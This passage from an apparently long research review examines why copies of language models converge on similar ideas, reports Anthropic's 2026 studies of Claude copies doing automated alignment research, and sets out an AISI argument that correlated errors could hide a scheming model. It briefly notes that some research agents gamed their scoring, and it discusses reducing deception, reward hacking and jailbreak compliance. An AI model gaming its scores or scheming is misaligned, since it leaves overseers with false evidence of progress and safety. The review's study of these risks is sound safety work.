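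Reasoning at length before answering narrowed the range of ideas from the two models that Chen and colleagues tested this way. With reasoning switched on, bridging motives rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and entropy fell for both. Giving the same two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also produced more bridging.

### What the comparison can't settle

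Each model answered once per reading list, so the entropies measure how much its answers vary across thousands of different problems. A laboratory also needs to know how much they vary when many copies receive the *same* problem, and the study gives only an upper limit on this. The entropy of the pooled answers can't be lower than the average entropy for the separate problems, so answers from copies working on one list would, on average, spread no more widely over the seven motives than the model's pooled answers do, and might spread much less. The same is true of people, though, and nobody asked several human teams to work from one list.

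The human ideas had also been filtered more. They come from thousands of teams who chose their own projects, ran experiments, presumably dropped some failures and passed peer review, whereas the models' ideas are first answers. If people's first ideas also tend to combine whatever they have just read, this filtering could explain some of the gap. It could explain the whole gap with the least bridge-prone model only if a bridging idea were about one-sixth as likely as any other idea to be published. For the most bridge-prone model, the figure is about one-thirteenth. Peer review alone probably isn't that selective, but the whole path from first thought to published paper might account for a good part of the difference.

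The task itself encourages bridging. A list of six papers with no other context almost invites the reader to combine them, and the original prompt described the model as a scientist skilled at "synthesizing ideas from existing literature". Chen and colleagues tried more neutral wording with two models. Bridging fell by about a tenth for one and rose slightly for the other, so this phrase wasn't the main cause. Both prompts still told the models to use only the papers provided. This ruled out bringing in a method from outside the problem's field, as the protein crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem for InnoCentive did.

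Reconstructing the reading lists may have introduced another bias. The people who wrote the papers knew about far more than the six works that a language model later picked out, including their own failed attempts. The program that extracted their ideas also looked for how each paper departed from earlier work, which could make a human idea sound less like a combination than it was. The labels are another weak point because GPT-5.4-mini, which assigned them, was also one of the nine models tested. Two members of the research team checked 150 of the labels and mostly agreed with them, but they could see each label before judging it.

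Even if the gap is real, sorting ideas into seven categories reveals little about how many different approaches the models proposed, because a thousand bridging ideas could each join a different pair of subjects. Bridging isn't bad in itself either, since papers that combine topics in surprising ways tend to be cited more. But papers that all influenced one project are already closely related, so joining them may not be very surprising.

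Chen and colleagues also used embeddings to compare the content of ideas from the same list. An embedding represents a text as a vector of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. Ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average similarity of 0.83. The human idea's similarity was 0.72 to Qwen's and 0.78 to DeepSeek's. The ideas from these two companies' models were therefore more like each other than like the human idea, which suggests that a second model may add less variety than a second person. It's hard to say how much less without a figure for two human teams working from the same list.

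### Counting duplicates

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, used a language model to generate 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates, and the count levelled off because nearly all the later ideas were repeats.

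Individually, the AI ideas were good. Expert reviewers gave them an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.8 for ideas by human researchers. The human researchers said the ideas they submitted were about average for them, so the AI ideas weren't being compared with their best work. Still, a laboratory that looked at one idea at a time would miss the repetition, which shows up only in a large set.

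The figure of 200 may exaggerate how much the ideas repeat. Each new idea had to differ from every earlier one, so the test became stricter as the list grew. If all 4,000 ideas were truly different, but any two had an independent 1-in-200 chance of scoring above 0.8 by accident, the expected number of survivors would still level off at 200. The real ideas surely did repeat a great deal, but measuring how much would require a similar test of human ideas, and Si and colleagues had only 49 of those.

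The same difficulty affects the best-known study of repetition in language models, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The study collected 50 answers from each of a large set of models to each of 100 open-ended questions from real users. For the 25 models it reports in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

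Some of this similarity is to be expected, because any two sensible answers to one question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Answers to unrelated questions, whose similarity was between 0.1 and 0.2, are therefore a poor baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead measured pairs of answers that addressed the same question with different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, though they don't claim to have ruled one out.

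Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the study's most famous example, in which models write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 new answers from fifteen models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%, along with dozens of rarer comparisons. Some answers offered several metaphors. Among those with only one, the variety was equivalent to 1.9 equally common metaphors.

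People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might favour the comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small survey to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers and discarded them.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a milder result in a test that gave each session different information. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, they gave a Claude Haiku model the biography and publication titles of 24 AI researchers, one at a time, and asked for a research direction for each. The answers fell into 22 distinct groups. The two repeated ideas both concerned uncertainty in the analysis of medical images, and each went to two researchers in the same area. Twenty-four ideas are too few to reveal a ceiling like the one Si and colleagues reported, but copies clearly don't all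 give the same answer when their starting texts differ.

### Product ideas

Unlike the studies of research ideas, research on new products has compared people and models on the same task. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues compared human and AI ideas for products that college students might buy for under $50. Consumers said they were more willing to buy the AI's products on average, and an AI idea was seven times as likely as a human one to be in the top tenth. But the AI ideas were less diverse as a set, both in this comparison and when the team reanalysed three earlier studies of creativity. Newer models produced more diverse ideas than older ones, but people's ideas were still more diverse.

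This result gives some support to a workforce of copies, but it may not apply to research. A company looking for one good product needs its best idea to be excellent, and the model was more likely to produce such an idea despite its narrower range. However, nobody can judge a new alignment method as quickly as shoppers can judge a cheap product from its description, and a model that produces ideas people like won't necessarily produce ideas that work.

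Using a model can make ideas less diverse even when people supply the original ideas. In an experiment by Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026, *Partnering with Generative AI*), 486 people proposed new uses for car sensors. When a model rewrote their ideas, quality rose but the ideas became more alike. When the model only asked questions or made suggestions, quality also rose and diversity didn't fall.

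Embeddings may exaggerate these differences between people and models. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give the example of two people who both recommended eating more fruit, but in such different words that the similarity was only 0.37. Two AI ideas, for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71 because their descriptions shared features such as sensors and a companion app. When Deng and colleagues instead sorted ideas for fitness products by meaning, independent sessions of a model were still less varied than independent people, so writing style alone doesn't explain the gap, at least for consumer products.

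### Why copies converge

Shared weights only partly explain why copies of one model have similar research ideas. Copies of any model share their weights, but some models give far more varied answers than others. The variety depends on how widely the weights spread probability over different ideas, and post-training changes this a great deal.

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a *base model*, and then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In post-training, the model usually learns to imitate example answers, then to favour the kind of answer that people or other models prefer, and finally to earn rewards for answers that pass a test. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the effect of each stage in Olmo 3, a small open model whose developers released the intermediate versions. They collected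 sixteen answers to each question in fifteen kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The two finished assistants kept 34% and 38% of the base model's diversity, while versions that had skipped the first two post-training stages and gone straight to rewards kept 93%.

The choice of training examples seems to matter as much as the method. The assistant that learned by imitating two other models lost 62% of its diversity at that stage, while the one trained on examples from more sources had lost 38% by the same point, despite a narrower starting point.

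Some of this loss is welcome, because a model that stops giving wrong answers will give fewer different answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 38% of the lost diversity on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. The finished assistants' stories were much less varied than the base model's, but an AI judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. A laboratory that went back to the base model would lose much of the ability it wants.

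Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the reasoning version from writing out its reasoning, but on almost every task its final answers did not regain their variety. Together with the results of Chen and colleagues, this suggests that reasoning can strengthen a model's preference for certain ideas but doesn't create it.

One proposed source of this similarity is *typicality bias*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the people who rate answers for training tend to prefer familiar text, so the model learns to produce typical answers. *Sample What You Say* (2026) also lists *sharpening*, in which training moves probability towards answers that were already likely. A small part of the training data can also lead a model to repeat specific details. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses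 and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Post-training can leave a model unable to choose at random even when it can describe what a random choice would look like. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models were prompted to choose among options at random with equal probability, they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. If a laboratory told a thousand copies to pick one of ten research directions at random, over 900 might pick the same one. The laboratory could avoid this by randomly assigning the directions itself.

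Deng and colleagues suggest that the similarity starts before post-training. Each person knows a different, tiny part of what humanity knows. A birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might suggest an app that plans walks along migration routes. A language model knows more than any one person and has learned from birdwatchers too, but its training merged their writing with everyone else's. No copy has spent years thinking mainly about birds, and every session draws on the same mixture.

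People's early ideas constrain their later ones, and Deng and colleagues found the same fixation in models, since each new idea is a continuation of text that contains the previous ones. One copy working alone for a long time may therefore be no better than one person at moving beyond its first ideas. But the model can often produce the missing ideas, because they got more variety from it than from people by giving each session a different ordinary background and having the model revise its lists of ideas.

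The sampling settings in these studies also removed some variety. At each step, Jiang and colleagues kept only enough of the most likely tokens to cover 90% of the probability. Some of the models in Chen and colleagues' study could choose from at most twenty tokens at a time. Looser settings don't seem to solve the problem, though. When Jiang and colleagues tried a looser setting with a much higher temperature, 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

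### How far numbers can compensate

If copies favour a few ideas but occasionally propose others, running more of them will uncover more ideas. Suppose each copy independently proposes one idea, and idea *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of being the one it proposes. After *N* proposals, the expected number of different ideas is

Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ]

where the sum runs over all the possible ideas. Each term is the chance that at least one copy has proposed that idea.

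With 1,000 possible ideas, the result depends heavily on how evenly the probability is spread among them. The table compares an even spread with two uneven ones, in which twenty popular ideas together have either most or half of the probability and the other 980 share the rest equally.

| Proposals | Even odds | 20 ideas hold 50% | 20 ideas hold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 632 | 412 | 115 |
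| 3,600 | 973 | 844 | 321 |
| 9,600 | 1,000 | 993 | 632 |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 954 |

When twenty ideas hold 90% of the probability, only about 100 of the first 1,000 proposals fall outside them, so the group finds about 115 different ideas in total. More proposals can make up for this concentration, but the group needs about 9,600, nearly ten times as many, to find the 632 ideas that an evenly spread group would find with 1,000.

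People's proposals also cluster on popular ideas. Suppose half of them go to the twenty popular ideas. Then it takes 5,000 copies to find as many ideas as 1,000 people, because people propose something unpopular five times as often as the copies do. In biomedical chemistry, about 86% of the links in published articles repeated known ones. If 86% of people's proposals went to the popular ideas, about 1,400 copies would match the 1,000 people. The number of copies needed therefore depends as much on how often people propose popular ideas as on how often the model does, and nobody has measured either for alignment research.

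How much duplicate proposals cost depends on when the laboratory notices them. Suppose each proposal takes an hour to test, at the $22 an hour that Anthropic's trial cost. Testing all 9,600 would cost about $211,000, while testing only the 632 distinct ones would cost about $14,000. Generating proposals is cheap by comparison, so duplicates needn't be expensive if someone can recognise them before testing starts. This is hard, because two ideas can look alike on paper but differ in a detail that decides whether they work.

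Some evidence supports this kind of compensation. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of AI product ideas from 100 to 1,000, the share of the range they covered kept increasing and came close to that of the human ideas. This contrasts with the plateau of about 200 research ideas, though the studies used different tasks and measures. Even with 1,000 ideas, the AI had difficulty reaching some parts of the human range.

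Those parts matter most if the solution to a problem lies in one of them. In the example where twenty ideas hold 90% of the probability, it takes about 29,000 proposals to have a 95% chance of reaching one particular unpopular idea. That is roughly the number of agents that Anthropic had running at once in August. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that all 980 unpopular ideas are equally likely, and real ones could be thousands of times less likely than that.

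If an idea has probability zero, its term in the formula is zero for every *N*, and no number of copies will propose it. Probabilities of exactly zero are rare unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, but in practice copies won't propose an idea that needs a fact nobody has discovered yet. These probabilities depend on the starting text, however. A copy that has just been given the results of an experiment that failed unexpectedly may readily propose an idea that it would almost never have proposed before.

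## Copies of Claude doing alignment research

In 2026, Anthropic twice had teams of Claude copies do alignment research for days at a time. These tests could show what copies do after they have run experiments and read one another's results, which studies of first ideas can't. In the April test, copies given different starting directions did much better than copies that chose their own, but in the August test, different starting ideas made no measurable difference.

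### Nine copies and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a small version of a central alignment problem: how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model stands in for the people. It labels which of two chat replies is better, making many mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. The copies had to find a training method that makes the larger model more accurate than the small one.

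The measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (score with the method − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the larger model would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the larger model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 within five days. Each copy had its own isolated workspace, posted its findings to a shared forum and could download the others' code. A remote server kept the correct labels and returned a score for each submission.

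The comparison favored the copies in three ways. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the copies' combined 800. They also tuned existing methods, while the copies could invent new ones. And the copies could submit as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods that happened to suit the test data, a problem Wen and colleagues acknowledge. These advantages seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the copies' best method also did well on a new kind of task.

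### With and without assigned directions

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine copies each. In one team, each copy began with a different, deliberately vague direction. One copy's prompt suggested interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and another's suggested reweighting the training data. The copies in the other team had no assigned directions. Anthropic reports that they soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score. The team with assigned directions scored 0.97.

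To track the spread of ideas, Claude sorted each proposal into one of eleven families, including self-training (in which a model learns from its own answers), data filtering, changes to the loss function and an "other" category. Wen and colleagues then calculated the idea entropy across the copies at each point in the run. Without assigned directions, the copies converged on a few families such as self-training. Assigning directions prevented this convergence, which Wen and colleagues call entropy collapse.

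The copies might have converged because they shared weights or because they read about the same successes on the forum. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) notes that the nine agents exchanged no direct messages, so they communicated mainly through the forum. But a trial during development suggests that the forum wasn't the only cause. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments began, and the pool was already heavily skewed towards self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it.

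That pool also led to much worse results than the vague directions did. Many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice, and copies committed to them wasted time they could have spent following up early results. A fixed workflow also worsened results. The copies did best when they had a starting point and could choose their own next steps.

Evolutionary search, a mechanical way of maintaining variety, also had drawbacks. It keeps and alters ideas according to their scores, and it can be designed to favour neglected directions. But because it uses only the scores, it may abandon a whole direction when one bad setting makes a good idea fail. A copy of Claude can instead read the training logs, fix the setting and try again.

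The evidence for assigning directions comes from only one team in each condition. Wen and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their entropy figures by resampling individual copies, but copies that read the same forum aren't independent, and a second pair of teams might have differed by less. A direction such as "Use interpretability tools" may also have helped because it was a useful research suggestion, and not just because it kept one copy's work different from the others'. No team received a single good direction for all nine copies to share. The result is good evidence that this list of directions helped on this problem, but weaker evidence that it helped by spreading the copies across different approaches.

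Even the copies that pursued similar ideas did far better than the two people. Assigning research directions raised the copies' score by at least 0.28, but they achieved more than half of their improvement over the human result without assigned directions.

### Several ways to succeed

Wen and colleagues describe five of the copies' methods in detail, and these differ a good deal from one another.

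| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Looks for a signal of truth in the larger model's internal activity, gives more weight to labels that agree with it, then rewards consistent answers | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the larger model groups them | 0.75 |
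| MDL curriculum | Trains on the teacher's most confident labels, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels on examples that the larger model has trouble learning | 0.62 |

All five scored well above 0.23, and some came from directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. In the terms of the search simulations, this landscape has several high peaks, so a team that searched only part of it could still find one. A narrow search would be more likely to fail on a problem with only one workable approach.

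Wen and colleagues ask whether diversity can replace research taste. The experiment supports this idea when every attempt gets a quick score, but it provides little evidence about how to choose between directions when testing each one takes months.

### Moving the methods elsewhere

The copies had searched for methods using chat data. When Wen and colleagues applied the best method to new tasks, with some retuning, its PGR was 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking computer code. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

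Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training systems. The improvement of half a point was within the noise. The full paper identifies the method as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describe it as the copies' best method. Anthropic therefore hasn't reported how the top method would do in production.

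The trial may have failed because the method needs the larger model to express clear preferences between replies, and Wen and colleagues asked for those preferences in only one basic way. They also conclude that the copies tend to exploit features of the models and data they work with. Assigning the copies different directions doesn't prevent this, because nine copies using nine different methods can all fit their work to the same dataset.

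### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger study of ten known ways models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model so that it misbehaved less.

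Four other agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of published methods. The five copies then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, a copy read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and posted the score. The copies proposed 1,601 methods across the ten failures.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would score about 43%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

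The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking, which is exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the copies had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### Narrow search and high scores

The August copies chose very similar training methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. For seven of the ten failures, at least 88% of the proposals used the same type of training.

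Anthropic says the copies mostly converged on methods that the research literature favours. The shared survey may partly explain this, since five people who had just read it might have made similar choices. The copies did sometimes change methods. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation when it began to score better.

Finer categories show more variety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families and calculated their entropy in a moving window of 41 methods. On average, the entropy stayed at about half its maximum and fell slightly over the run. With eight families, half the maximum is 1.5 bits, equivalent to using 2.8 families equally. Meanwhile, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run and kept rising.

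Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude from this that breadth of exploration doesn't correlate with performance, but the evidence is thin. The best score so far can never fall, so it will tend to rise whether the search is broad or narrow. The teams working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end and closed 57%, 40% and 96% of the gap respectively, but the ten problems differ too much in difficulty for us to learn much from comparing them.

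Another experiment in the same paper suggests that copies can make much less progress when they are confined to the wrong family of methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reran the work on sycophancy with rules that allowed only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The copies could construct any training data except benchmark data or answers copied from a stronger model. They proposed more methods than in any other version of the run, yet the best closed only 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% without the restriction. When the rules also allowed one form of self-distillation, which keeps the model's answers close to those of a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%.

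These are single runs on one failure, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the copies' narrow search worked because they had converged on a good family of methods. If they had all preferred ordinary fine-tuning, more attempts would probably not have made up for the weaker method.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each person could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the copies' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

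The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, though, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison. The copies' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which favours lucky results. On deception, Anthropic reports that the copies closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%, but the first figure averages each team's best method across several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. The copies' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

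The copies' low cost makes the result more impressive. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid the researchers $150 an hour, while a copy costs about $4 an hour, excluding training runs. Five copies working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. Roughly the same budget could buy either one untested idea from a human or a full run by a team of copies, although the run also needs a good deal of computing power.

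Claude models rated the human ideas as somewhat more surprising than the copies' ideas. On a scale of 1 to 100, the human ideas averaged 42, a random sample of the copies' ideas averaged 33, and the copies' winning methods averaged 36. These ratings don't measure how much the people's ideas differed from one another, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not report. The best human idea for deception was similar to the copies' best method. Both train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure.

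### Different starting ideas that didn't last

Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared 30 teams of copies that each started from a human researcher's idea with 30 that chose their own direction. They instructed each team in the first group to implement its idea faithfully, then improve it, and to drop it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups performed about equally well. If the copies had lacked good ideas of their own, starting from a researcher's idea should have helped them.

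Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested variety more directly in an experiment on jailbreaks. They ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five copies shared one idea, and seven in which each copy had a different idea. The teams with five ideas searched more widely at first, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for those with a shared idea. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run all the teams were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 families out of eight. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the margin of error.

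This experiment is better evidence than the April comparison in one respect, because it has seven teams of each kind. But the copies with different ideas soon did the same thing as everyone else, so it tests only a brief period of variety and can't show what would have happened if the variety had lasted.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner pushed the copies of Claude toward unusual ideas in two further runs, one on sycophancy and one on power seeking. The copies could train a method only if another Claude model rated it above 60 for surprise. The winning methods' surprise ratings rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, well above the ratings of human ideas for the same failures.

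The results were mixed. On sycophancy, the filter raised the share of the gap closed from 23% to 34%, but the winning method did worse in conversations run by Petri, a tool that uses one model to probe another for bad behaviour. On power seeking, both runs closed 41% of the gap, and the novel method was much safer in the Petri conversations. So when the rules required unusual methods, the copies could produce ones that worked, but they rarely chose such methods otherwise. Filtering for surprise doesn't guarantee that the copies try different ideas, since five copies could all work on the same surprising one.

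Removing the forum seemed to make the copies' results worse, even though the forum is an obvious possible cause of their convergence. In a single run on sycophancy without the forum, the copies closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% with it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn, however, that repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these two results did, so the evidence of harm is only suggestive. In April, Wen and colleagues had got their best results by giving every copy full local access to the others' findings. Neither result supports the conclusion, drawn from some network models, that researchers should share less.

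### Why the two studies may disagree

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in a team | Nine of Claude Opus 4.6 | Five of Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Background provided | Code for published methods | Survey of published methods |
| Different starting points | Vague directions | Researchers' detailed proposals |
| Did the spread last? | Yes | No, it was gone after about 20 methods |
| Teams in the comparison | One of each kind | Seven of each kind |
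| Effect on the score | From under 0.69 to 0.97 | None detected |

Nobody has tested what accounts for the difference, so any explanation is a hypothesis. The simplest is that a diversity of methods helps only as long as the copies maintain it. They kept pursuing different families of method in April but not in August. A vague direction may be easier to stay with, because a copy can try many versions of "reweight the data" before running out of options. A detailed proposal can fail in an afternoon, and the copy can then switch to whatever scores well on the leaderboard.

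The problems may also have needed different amounts of exploration. In April, the published methods that the two people tuned had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so there was a lot to gain from trying other approaches. For the August failures, promising methods had already been published, and refining one of them was often enough. This would fit the simulations by Grim and colleagues, in which the best solvers won on smooth landscapes.

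The shared survey could have had a similar effect by giving every team, with or without human ideas, a good place to start. Opus 4.8 may also need less guidance than Opus 4.6 did. Chance is also possible, since April's comparison involved only two teams. An experiment could separate some of these explanations by running several teams of the same model on both kinds of problem and keeping some copies on their assigned directions throughout.

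Neither study shows whether copies explore less than people, because neither included a human team of the same size. Nine alignment researchers working together for five days with the same forum and scoring server might also have converged on the first method that did well. The 28 people in August worked separately and never saw one another's results, so their ideas can't show how a human team would have behaved.

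### What a score makes possible

Both studies gave the copies a quick and fairly reliable way to tell whether an idea had worked, which much alignment research lacks. Hong and Page's solvers have the same advantage. With a score, a team can try 150 methods and keep the best, so many attempts can make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. Anthropic says that for the April study it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say their results may not carry over to open-ended research, and another version of their paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

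Even a good score measures only part of the goal. One August team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, and saw results from only one benchmark. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made a third worse (−11.9%). When Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Petri to test four deception methods from different points on the leaderboard, the winner did no better than one from the middle. Some agents in both studies also gamed the scoring. A wider search might improve a benchmark score without improving the behaviour people care about, or the reverse.

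Slow experiments would also reduce the value of having many copies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so a team might be able to test ten ideas where it could once have tested hundreds. Choosing ten that differ in useful ways would then matter much more.

### Open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research tasks without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers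 who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly justified experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and unclear writing. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but had made little progress on the questions.

The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left before its deadline, but it never changed course again and wrote a paper arguing that what it had tried to build was impossible.

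Both agents could start subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely used them to start over. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get locked into an early view.

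A different model didn't solve the problem. Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about changing data to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent longer trying different hypotheses and found a more realistic dataset, but ran experiments too small to be convincing and made no new contribution. Although this is only one run on one question, it is a reason to doubt that adding a second company's model would supply what the first one lacks.

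The study has limits. It covers only two questions. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The original authors had also spent months on their work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have influenced the design. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

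Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to one lead agent, so they didn't test whether a team of copies would have done better. Assigned directions might have helped by keeping one copy on each of the six approaches that the single agent dropped within fourteen hours. But if every copy had tested its approach on a dataset too small to show an effect, all six would probably still have given up too early. The team would also have had no score to show which approach was working, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in work that is hard to check can go unnoticed.

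## When copies check one another's work

A laboratory that runs thousands of copies won't have enough people to read everything they write, so it will probably ask other copies to review it. But copies can try many approaches and still make the same mistakes. Suppose every copy believes models that admit small errors will also be honest about serious ones. The copies could develop a dozen different training methods, score each by how readily the trained model admits small errors, and approve one another's conclusions. If that belief is false, all of those conclusions could be wrong.

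### How honest research could mislead a laboratory

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argued that mistakes like this could lead a laboratory to deploy a dangerous model. They assume that the agents aren't sabotaging the research, and they set aside the case in which everybody knows that nobody has found a way to align the next model. Their argument has four premises.

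1. Before deploying its next model, a laboratory needs an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).
2. Making this estimate involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. The research will therefore contain errors that nobody notices, and these will be harder to find in agents' work than in people's.
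4. The laboratory can't count on later experience to reveal the errors, because by then it may have deployed a dangerous model.

The hard tasks include interpreting indirect evidence and combining many results that may all be wrong for the same reason. Evidence is often indirect because nobody can safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as the model's honesty in tests or signals in its internal activity, and someone then has to judge how much these reveal about its behaviour in deployment.

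Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons agents' errors would be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that people overlook. Agents may produce too much research for people to follow, or use arguments that people can't understand. Copies also share weights and training, so their errors are more correlated. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can see it.

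A mistake can be easier to catch when the reviewer would never have made it. If a model chooses a bad file name, a person might notice it at once, while another copy of the model might see nothing odd about it. This is a reason to keep people among the reviewers, provided they have time to look.

The premise about later experience is most convincing for highly capable models. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, so laboratories can still learn from many of their mistakes. A laboratory may also know that agents' research is unreliable and give it less weight, which would waste much of the research but avoid false confidence. But to decide how much weight to give it, the laboratory would need to know how correlated the copies' errors are.

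### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine agents writing ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten might assume the "persona selection model", a theory that training selects one of the characters a model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading, even if each reports its own results accurately.

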